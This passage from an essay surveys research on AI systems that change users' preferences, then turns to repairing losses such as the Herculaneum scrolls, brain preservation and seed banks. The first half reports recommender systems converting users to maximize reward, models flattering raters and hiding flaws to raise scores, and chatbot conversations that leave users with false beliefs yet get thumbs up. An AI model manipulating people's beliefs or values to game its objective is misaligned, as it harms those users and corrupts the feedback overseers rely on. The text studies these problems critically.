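Leaving Bob alone throughout scores 0 on all three. A system that maximizes current preferences will therefore convert him whenever it has three or more steps to recover the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do something close to this, because they add up engagement as it happens.

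In this example the harm is easy to reverse, since Bob recovers as soon as the system stops. The correction loop still fails, because after the first step he no longer wants the system to stop. A reviewer would find one complaint followed by nine approvals. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences would not necessarily help, because he may ask for more of the same.

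They also prove a result about changes that a person cannot reverse. Suppose that a system can permanently move someone from one reward function to another, and that her long-run average reward, scored by whichever function she has at the time, is higher after the change. Then a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing her, whether or not she wanted to change. For example, if the change loses 50 units of reward once and then gains 1 per step, the gains outweigh the loss after 50 steps.

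Shortening the system's horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. A feed that optimizes only for the next step may show clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but no single horizon avoids both problems.

### Which preferences should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what a system should maximize when preferences can change, and find a serious cost in each.

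| Preferences that judge the system | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person had at the start | Holds her to views she may have good reason to abandon |
| Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Those she has now, ignoring all later steps | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on that course |
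| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their course unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide what she should want |
| Every set she could come to have, all of which must prefer the system to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences can lock them in, although this choice may look safest because it takes his original objection into account. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and it will convert him again if he loses interest. This lock-in can happen without anyone intending it, unlike the deliberate entrenchment of a ruler's values.

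A system that holds to a person's initial preferences can also make that person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every day as a poet at −10.

Judging a system by people's final preferences has the opposite fault. It lets people judge with hindsight, which is often wiser, but the system can earn a perfect score by changing what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people score an answer after reading it. A model can raise that score by giving a better answer, or by flattering the reader and hiding the answer's flaws.

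The last standard in the table, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious. It allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer having the system to not having it. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to even one conspiracy theory. It would also stop a system from doing anything that some possible later self might dislike, however unreasonably.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, but they are not entirely pessimistic. People often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of which wishes count.

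### Chatbot conversations that users rate highly

A chatbot can influence a person through a long private conversation, which is harder for outsiders to observe than a public feed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used language models to classify the conversations. In a validation test, over 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

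The researchers assessed whether conversations could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential", because transcripts rarely show what happened afterwards. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

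These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then regretted it and felt that the words were not theirs. The researchers detected no case where a user's value judgements had been distorted.

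That zero is hard to interpret because the method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone who has fully adopted a new value has nothing to regret, so a complete change of values would look the same in this data as no change at all. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as evidence that distortion did not happen.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs up much less often, probably because many of these users already regretted what they had done. A developer who relied on ratings to correct the system would therefore learn about the messages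 people wished they had not sent, but would get positive feedback on conversations that left users with false beliefs.

The ratings do not prove that people like being misled, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much, so this model would not have made the problem much worse or corrected it.

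### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, argues that a system in regular contact with people cannot avoid influencing them, so designers should limit how it does so. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being only under five constraints. The system should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. The system should also limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

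The limit on change is the most precise of the five. It compares the person's preferences under the system, π, with those she would have had under a baseline, π₀:

Σₜ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

Here d is a distance between average preferences at time t, and B is the total budget. There is also a limit on the distance at each step.

The formula adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change uses more of the budget than a passing one. Few other proposals address permanence so directly. Suppose a feed moves a user's opinion five points from where it would otherwise be. If the effect fades by a point a week, it uses 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 units of the budget. If it stays at five points for 50 weeks, it uses 250.

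The formula also misses some changes because it compares averages. A feed that was equally likely to push a user ten points left or ten points right would use none of the budget, although it was certain to change her. The robot planning a route across thin ice had a similar problem, because averaging its possible futures hid the risk of a fall. Designers could instead measure the distance in each possible future and then average those distances.

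Kanwal and Tran have the person look back and judge by the preferences she ends up with, so her judgment is not an independent check. Bob would pass this test enthusiastically, so the other constraints would have to protect him, for instance by counting his new beliefs as factual errors. But the constraint on factual errors deliberately excludes moral disagreements, so it would not stop a system that changed his values without telling him anything false.

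Kanwal and Tran present a framework rather than a working method. They leave open how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, since comparing it with no teaching would penalize the AI for everything a student learned to care about. They also accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

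### When a change of mind is not a loss

Education and friendship change what people want, and few people would want to go without either. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who hates music lessons at first and later loves them. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story behind an example can reverse people's judgement of it, even when the mathematics stays the same. The size and direction of a change in preferences are therefore not enough to tell whether it was a loss. That depends on how the change came about and what the person thought of it.

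One test is whether people consented to the change beforehand. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deferring to someone else as harmful in itself, but they worry most when it happens without informed consent or safeguards. It is hard, however, to consent to a change in your own values. A child who has never enjoyed music, for example, cannot know what she would be agreeing to by learning to enjoy it. Consent is also easy to assume when nobody has given it. Most of the X users were on the algorithmic feed before the experiment, but it was the default, so their use of it is weak evidence that they had agreed to have their opinions changed.

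Another test is based on the method of influence. Deceiving someone, or exploiting their personal crisis, is manipulation even if they are later glad of the result. This test is easy to apply to a chatbot that confirms a delusion. It is less clear for a feed, which may change opinions merely by choosing which true and sincere posts to put at the top.

People's later reflection on a change in their preferences is more useful if they can see how the change happened. X could show users which accounts they had started following since they turned the algorithm on, and ask whether they wanted to keep them. Some would keep them, knowing how they had found them, and it would be hard to call their change of mind a loss. Others would unfollow them. This would not work for people who had changed so much that they welcomed every step, but it would give the rest grounds to object. It also requires a record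 of users' earlier state.

People whose preferences have been changed may not want the old ones restored, a problem that did not arise with lakes or databases. A user whose views on Ukraine have shifted, for example, now holds the new views sincerely. A platform that discovered its feed had changed users' views could turn the algorithm off, tell users about the effect and offer to reset their accounts. But moving their opinions back without asking would be changing their minds for them again.

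## Whether more capable AI could repair losses that look permanent

The eruption of Mount Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa at Herculaneum and turned the papyrus scrolls in the villa's library to charcoal. Excavators found the scrolls in the 18th century, but people who tried to open them often cracked or shattered them. Hundreds stayed closed, and nobody could read them without damaging them. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read parts of several scrolls without opening them.

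*Thought to be lost forever* (Howarth, 2026) describes the eruption as both an annihilation and an act of preservation. The charred library is the only large one to survive from classical antiquity.

### Reading a scroll without opening it

*Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A particle accelerator sends intense X-rays through the scroll, and a computer builds a three-dimensional image made of cubes 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Software traces the rolled sheet through this image, people correct the trace where it has jumped to a neighbouring layer, and another program flattens the result.

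The ink is hard to see because it and the charred papyrus are both mostly carbon. The researchers first trained a neural network to detect ink using broken-off fragments, where infrared photographs show the writing. They then ran it on a closed scroll, picked out the most convincing traces, and trained it again on those.

A network like this might produce letters that aren't there, so the researchers showed it only tiny patches and never taught it letters, words or Greek. It marks where ink is likely, and letters appear only when people put the patches together. Nine specialists in ancient papyri then transcribed and checked the text. In another scroll, a sharper scan later made the ink directly visible, and it matched what networks had found in 2023, which is strong evidence that the readings are real.

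The first word read from the unopened Herculaneum scrolls was "purple", in 2023. By February 2024, the Vesuvius Challenge, the public competition behind much of this work, had revealed 15 columns, about 5% of one scroll (Vesuvius Challenge, 2024). The scroll's author, probably the philosopher Philodemus, asks whether scarce foods give more pleasure than plentiful ones, and thinks they don't. Most of the organizers had thought the chance of getting this far within the year was below 30%.

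Herculaneum Society's *$60,000 First Title Prize Awarded* (2025) reports the first title read from inside a closed scroll, Philodemus's *On Vices*. In June 2026, Angelotti and colleagues announced that they had read all the surviving text of the scroll PHerc. 1667, a work on ethics that is probably Stoic. They also identified another scroll as book 8 of Philodemus's *On Gods*, of which scholars had securely known only book 1.

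The Vesuvius Challenge prize list records the first letters from five more scrolls or parts of scrolls in October and November 2026. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) recounts that, for one of these, several teams had the same eight letters for almost a month, followed by faint marks that could have been an M or an N. A slightly clearer image then revealed one more stroke, which showed that the marks were the two letters A and I. The phrase probably means "that which is in itself desirable".

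Most of the library is still unread. Angelotti and colleagues count 659 catalogue entries for unopened material, including 179 scrolls that may be nearly complete and could contain 21,000 to 36,000 columns. Tracing the papyrus takes a lot of labour, which cost more than $100 per square centimetre in the early work. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* offers $1 million to whoever makes another complete scroll readable by next June with at most eight hours of human input.

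### The case for repair

PHerc. 1667 received a readability score of zero after people opened part of it in the 1980s, according to the University of Kentucky, which pioneered the scanning work. That score was fair at the time, but technology improves, and some of the losses that experts now call permanent will probably prove repairable too.

Many damaged things still contain the information needed to repair them. The pieces of a broken vase show how they fit together, and old bones may contain readable DNA. Other repairs don't depend on lost information. People know what a clear lake looks like, and they leave lakes murky mainly because cleaning them is slow and expensive.

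AI could help with both kinds of repair by making research and labour much cheaper. If it speeds up progress as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a repair that now seems a hundred years away might be only ten years away. Holding AI back to protect old woodland could then delay the tools that would restore it.

This is a good argument, and the scrolls show that expert pessimism can be badly wrong. But the scrolls are a favourable example, because the eruption happened to leave the ink in place.

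### Information that is gone

Reading PHerc. 1667 "in full" means reading everything that was left of it. In 1782 the scroll's diameter was more than twice what it is now. The length of papyrus in a roll grows with the square of its diameter, so if the layers were about equally tight, less than a quarter of the 1782 length remains. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) explains that people destroyed the outer layers while trying to open the scroll in the 19th century, in 1969 and in the 1980s. The surviving core is also only 8 cm tall, down from 19 to 24 cm, so the researchers read at most about a tenth of the original book.

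Their transcription of the scroll marks two kinds of doubt. A dot under a letter means the ink is there but hard to make out, so a better scan might show which letter it is. Square brackets mean the papyrus is missing and a scholar has supplied the letters, which no scan can confirm.

People often can't tell which kind of loss they are dealing with. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026), tightly packed papyrus scatters the X-rays into a haze that software may never fully remove. When no ink appears, there may be none, or the methods may be too weak to find it. Failing to recover something therefore doesn't prove it is gone, but nobody should assume it is still there.

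A more capable AI system could infer more from the surviving evidence about a damaged Greek text, but it could not determine which passage was the original if the evidence fit several equally well. If a million different passages fit equally well, the best possible guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The system could still fill the gaps with excellent Greek, which may make a wrong guess more convincing.

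As most physicists understand the basic laws, the exact present state of the universe determines its past, so nothing ever destroys information completely. If someone burns a letter, the ash, smoke, heat and light together still carry the text in principle, so physics might seem to offer more hope of recovering it.

To read the burned letter, someone would have to measure almost every particle involved with impossible precision. In air, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's path by roughly a hundred, so an error of a billionth of the molecule's width grows larger than the molecule within five collisions, or about a billionth of a second. Some of the fire's light has also escaped into space, where nothing can catch up with it. The law holds for the universe as a whole, but no one can use it to recover the letter.

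### Preserving brains after death

Some people hope that even death will become repairable. They arrange to have their brains preserved, usually with chemicals, extreme cold or both, so that later technology can revive them or run a working copy of their brains on a computer. *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (epocrates, 2026) reports that several hundred people have chosen preservation and thousands more have signed up.

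The hope of reviving people whose brains have been preserved depends on whether the brain's structure stores memories. *Structural brain preservation* points to surgery in which doctors cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely unchanged, so neither can depend on continuous electrical activity.

A living brain can pause, but this does not show that anyone could read memories from a dead one. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on how likely it was that an ideally preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have had a figure near the median in mind. Only 7% to 12% of the scientists contacted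 replied, and one of the researchers works for a foundation with an interest in preservation.

Research on the worm *C. elegans* gives reasons for both hope and doubt. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that learned a behaviour and still showed it after being frozen and revived. One of its authors ran that experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. But scientists still cannot reproduce the worm's brain activity on a computer, even though they have the complete wiring diagram of its roughly 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone is not enough.

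Brain preservation also has to work in practice. Nectome, a company that sells the service, says in *Less Dead* that its method preserves every synapse, or connection between neurons. But *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* explains that brains stored in fluid keep their shape for decades but gradually lose some chemical detail, and that ice crystals can damage cells when brains are frozen.

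A preserved brain may have to wait about a century, since the median neuroscientist in the survey expected a working computer copy of a human brain around 2125. If a storage facility had a 1% chance of failing each year, a brain stored in 2026 would have about a 37% chance of lasting until then. Even if the original preservation had gone perfectly, the chance that readable memories would still exist would be about 28% based on the optimistic group's estimates and 4% based on the pessimistic group's.

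People also disagree about whether a copy would be the same person. Catherine Liang, another researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, worries about a process that copies someone's consciousness while the original dies. Such a process might give the family someone who remembers them without helping the person who died.

Brain preservation cannot help most people. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and almost all of them are buried or cremated, which destroys the brain's structure. Someone killed in an accident caused by an AI system would rarely reach a preservation team before the brain began to decay. For practical purposes, designers should treat any death their systems cause as irreversible.

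### The cost of waiting for a repair

Even a successful repair does not give people back the years they spent without what they lost. Suppose that without a repair, people would lose 100 units a year for a century, or 10,000 in total, and that there is a 60% chance somebody repairs the loss after 20 years. People lose 2,000 if the repair comes and 10,000 if it does not, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 5,200.

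The table gives the expected loss for other chances and dates.

| Repair would come after | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7,300 | 4,600 | 1,900 |
| 20 years | 7,600 | 5,200 | 2,800 |
| 50 years | 8,500 | 7,000 | 5,500 |

In this example, the prospect of repair cuts the expected loss from 10,000 to 5,200, but 2,000 would remain even if the repair were certain. With these numbers, making the repair more likely also helps more than making it faster. Raising the chance from 60% to 90% reduces the expected loss by 2,400, while halving the wait from 20 years to ten at a 60% chance reduces it by 600. Faster research could shorten some waits, but trees would still need decades to grow.

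### The repairer's own objective

Repairing large losses would need a capable AI system, and that system would have an objective too. Relying on it to undo damage from an earlier system's incomplete objective assumes that people can give the later, more powerful system a better one, and the damage is evidence that they find this difficult.

The scrolls show how a repair could go wrong in this way. If Angelotti and colleagues had rewarded their network for producing text that scholars found readable, it could have scored well by inventing plausible Greek. They avoided this by training it only to find ink, and they could compare its output with ink that people can see. A rebuilt woodland would be harder to check. A system might bring back the trees and birds that its objective counted but leave out insects that nobody had recorded, and that the objective behind the original clearing had not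 mentioned either.

The argument is only partly circular, because many repairs need only a narrow tool. An ink detector doesn't have to share anyone's values if people can check its work. The difficulty is greatest with repairs too large or complicated for people to check, which are also the ones that most need advanced AI. If people have lost control to an entrenched ruler or an AI system, those who want a repair may be unable to order one.

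A failed repair can also make things worse. The people who destroyed the outer layers of PHerc. 1667 were trying to recover its text.

### Carelessness and patience

People who expect a repair may take less care to prevent the loss. In the example above, someone who believes that repair after 20 years has a 60% chance should pay up to 5,200 for prevention. If the true chance is 30%, prevention is worth 7,600, so she will wrongly refuse any measure that costs between 5,200 and 7,600. The IUCN SSC raises the same concern in its warning about reviving extinct species. A developer has a further reason to be optimistic if it profits from releasing a system early and other people bear the losses.

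The same expectation can also be a reason for patience. If the people who opened PHerc. 1667 in 1969 had foreseen the scans of the 2020s, they would have had good reason to leave it closed. Federica Nicolardi, the project's lead papyrologist, says in Marianas Variety's *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time* that scholars no longer have to choose between preserving the scrolls and reading them. People who believe that better tools are coming should therefore take more care of what those tools would need, rather than cite future technology as a reason to let it disappear.

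### Seed banks, frozen cells and archives

Storing samples and records is often cheap compared with what people could lose. Suppose that storage costs 2 units a year, or 200 over the century, and raises the chance of repair after 20 years from 30% to 60%. The expected loss falls from 7,600 to 5,200, so spending 200 on storage saves 2,400. Preventing the loss would save the whole 7,600 and is still better if people can afford it. Storage is most useful for things people cannot fully protect or do not know they are endangering.

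Seed banks have already worked this way, as frozen cells did for the black-footed ferret. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds duplicates of seeds from other collections. During the Syrian civil war, scientists lost access to an important seed bank near Aleppo. In 2015 they began withdrawing their duplicates from Svalbard to grow new stock in Lebanon and Morocco. They didn't need advanced AI because they had stored the seeds before the war.

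Stored seeds gradually lose the ability to sprout, so staff have to grow fresh ones from time to time.

A record can also contain less than the original. The scroll scans take up as much as 300 terabytes each and would save a great deal of text if fire destroyed the library in Naples. But the Vesuvius Challenge team found that ink shows more clearly when scans divide a scroll into cubes 1.1 thousandths of a millimetre wide instead of the usual 2.4. Halving the width of the cubes produces eight times as much data, so scanning whole scrolls that finely is not yet practical. Librarians need to keep both the scrolls and the scans, because the scrolls still hold detail that the scans have missed.

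Collectors also tend to store what they already value. A seed bank that accepted only known crops would have missed the Mexican wild corn, so it is safer to sample every kind of plant on a site. The designers of a land-management system could require this on each plot before the system clears it. The woodland would still be lost, but a later attempt to restore it could use the samples.
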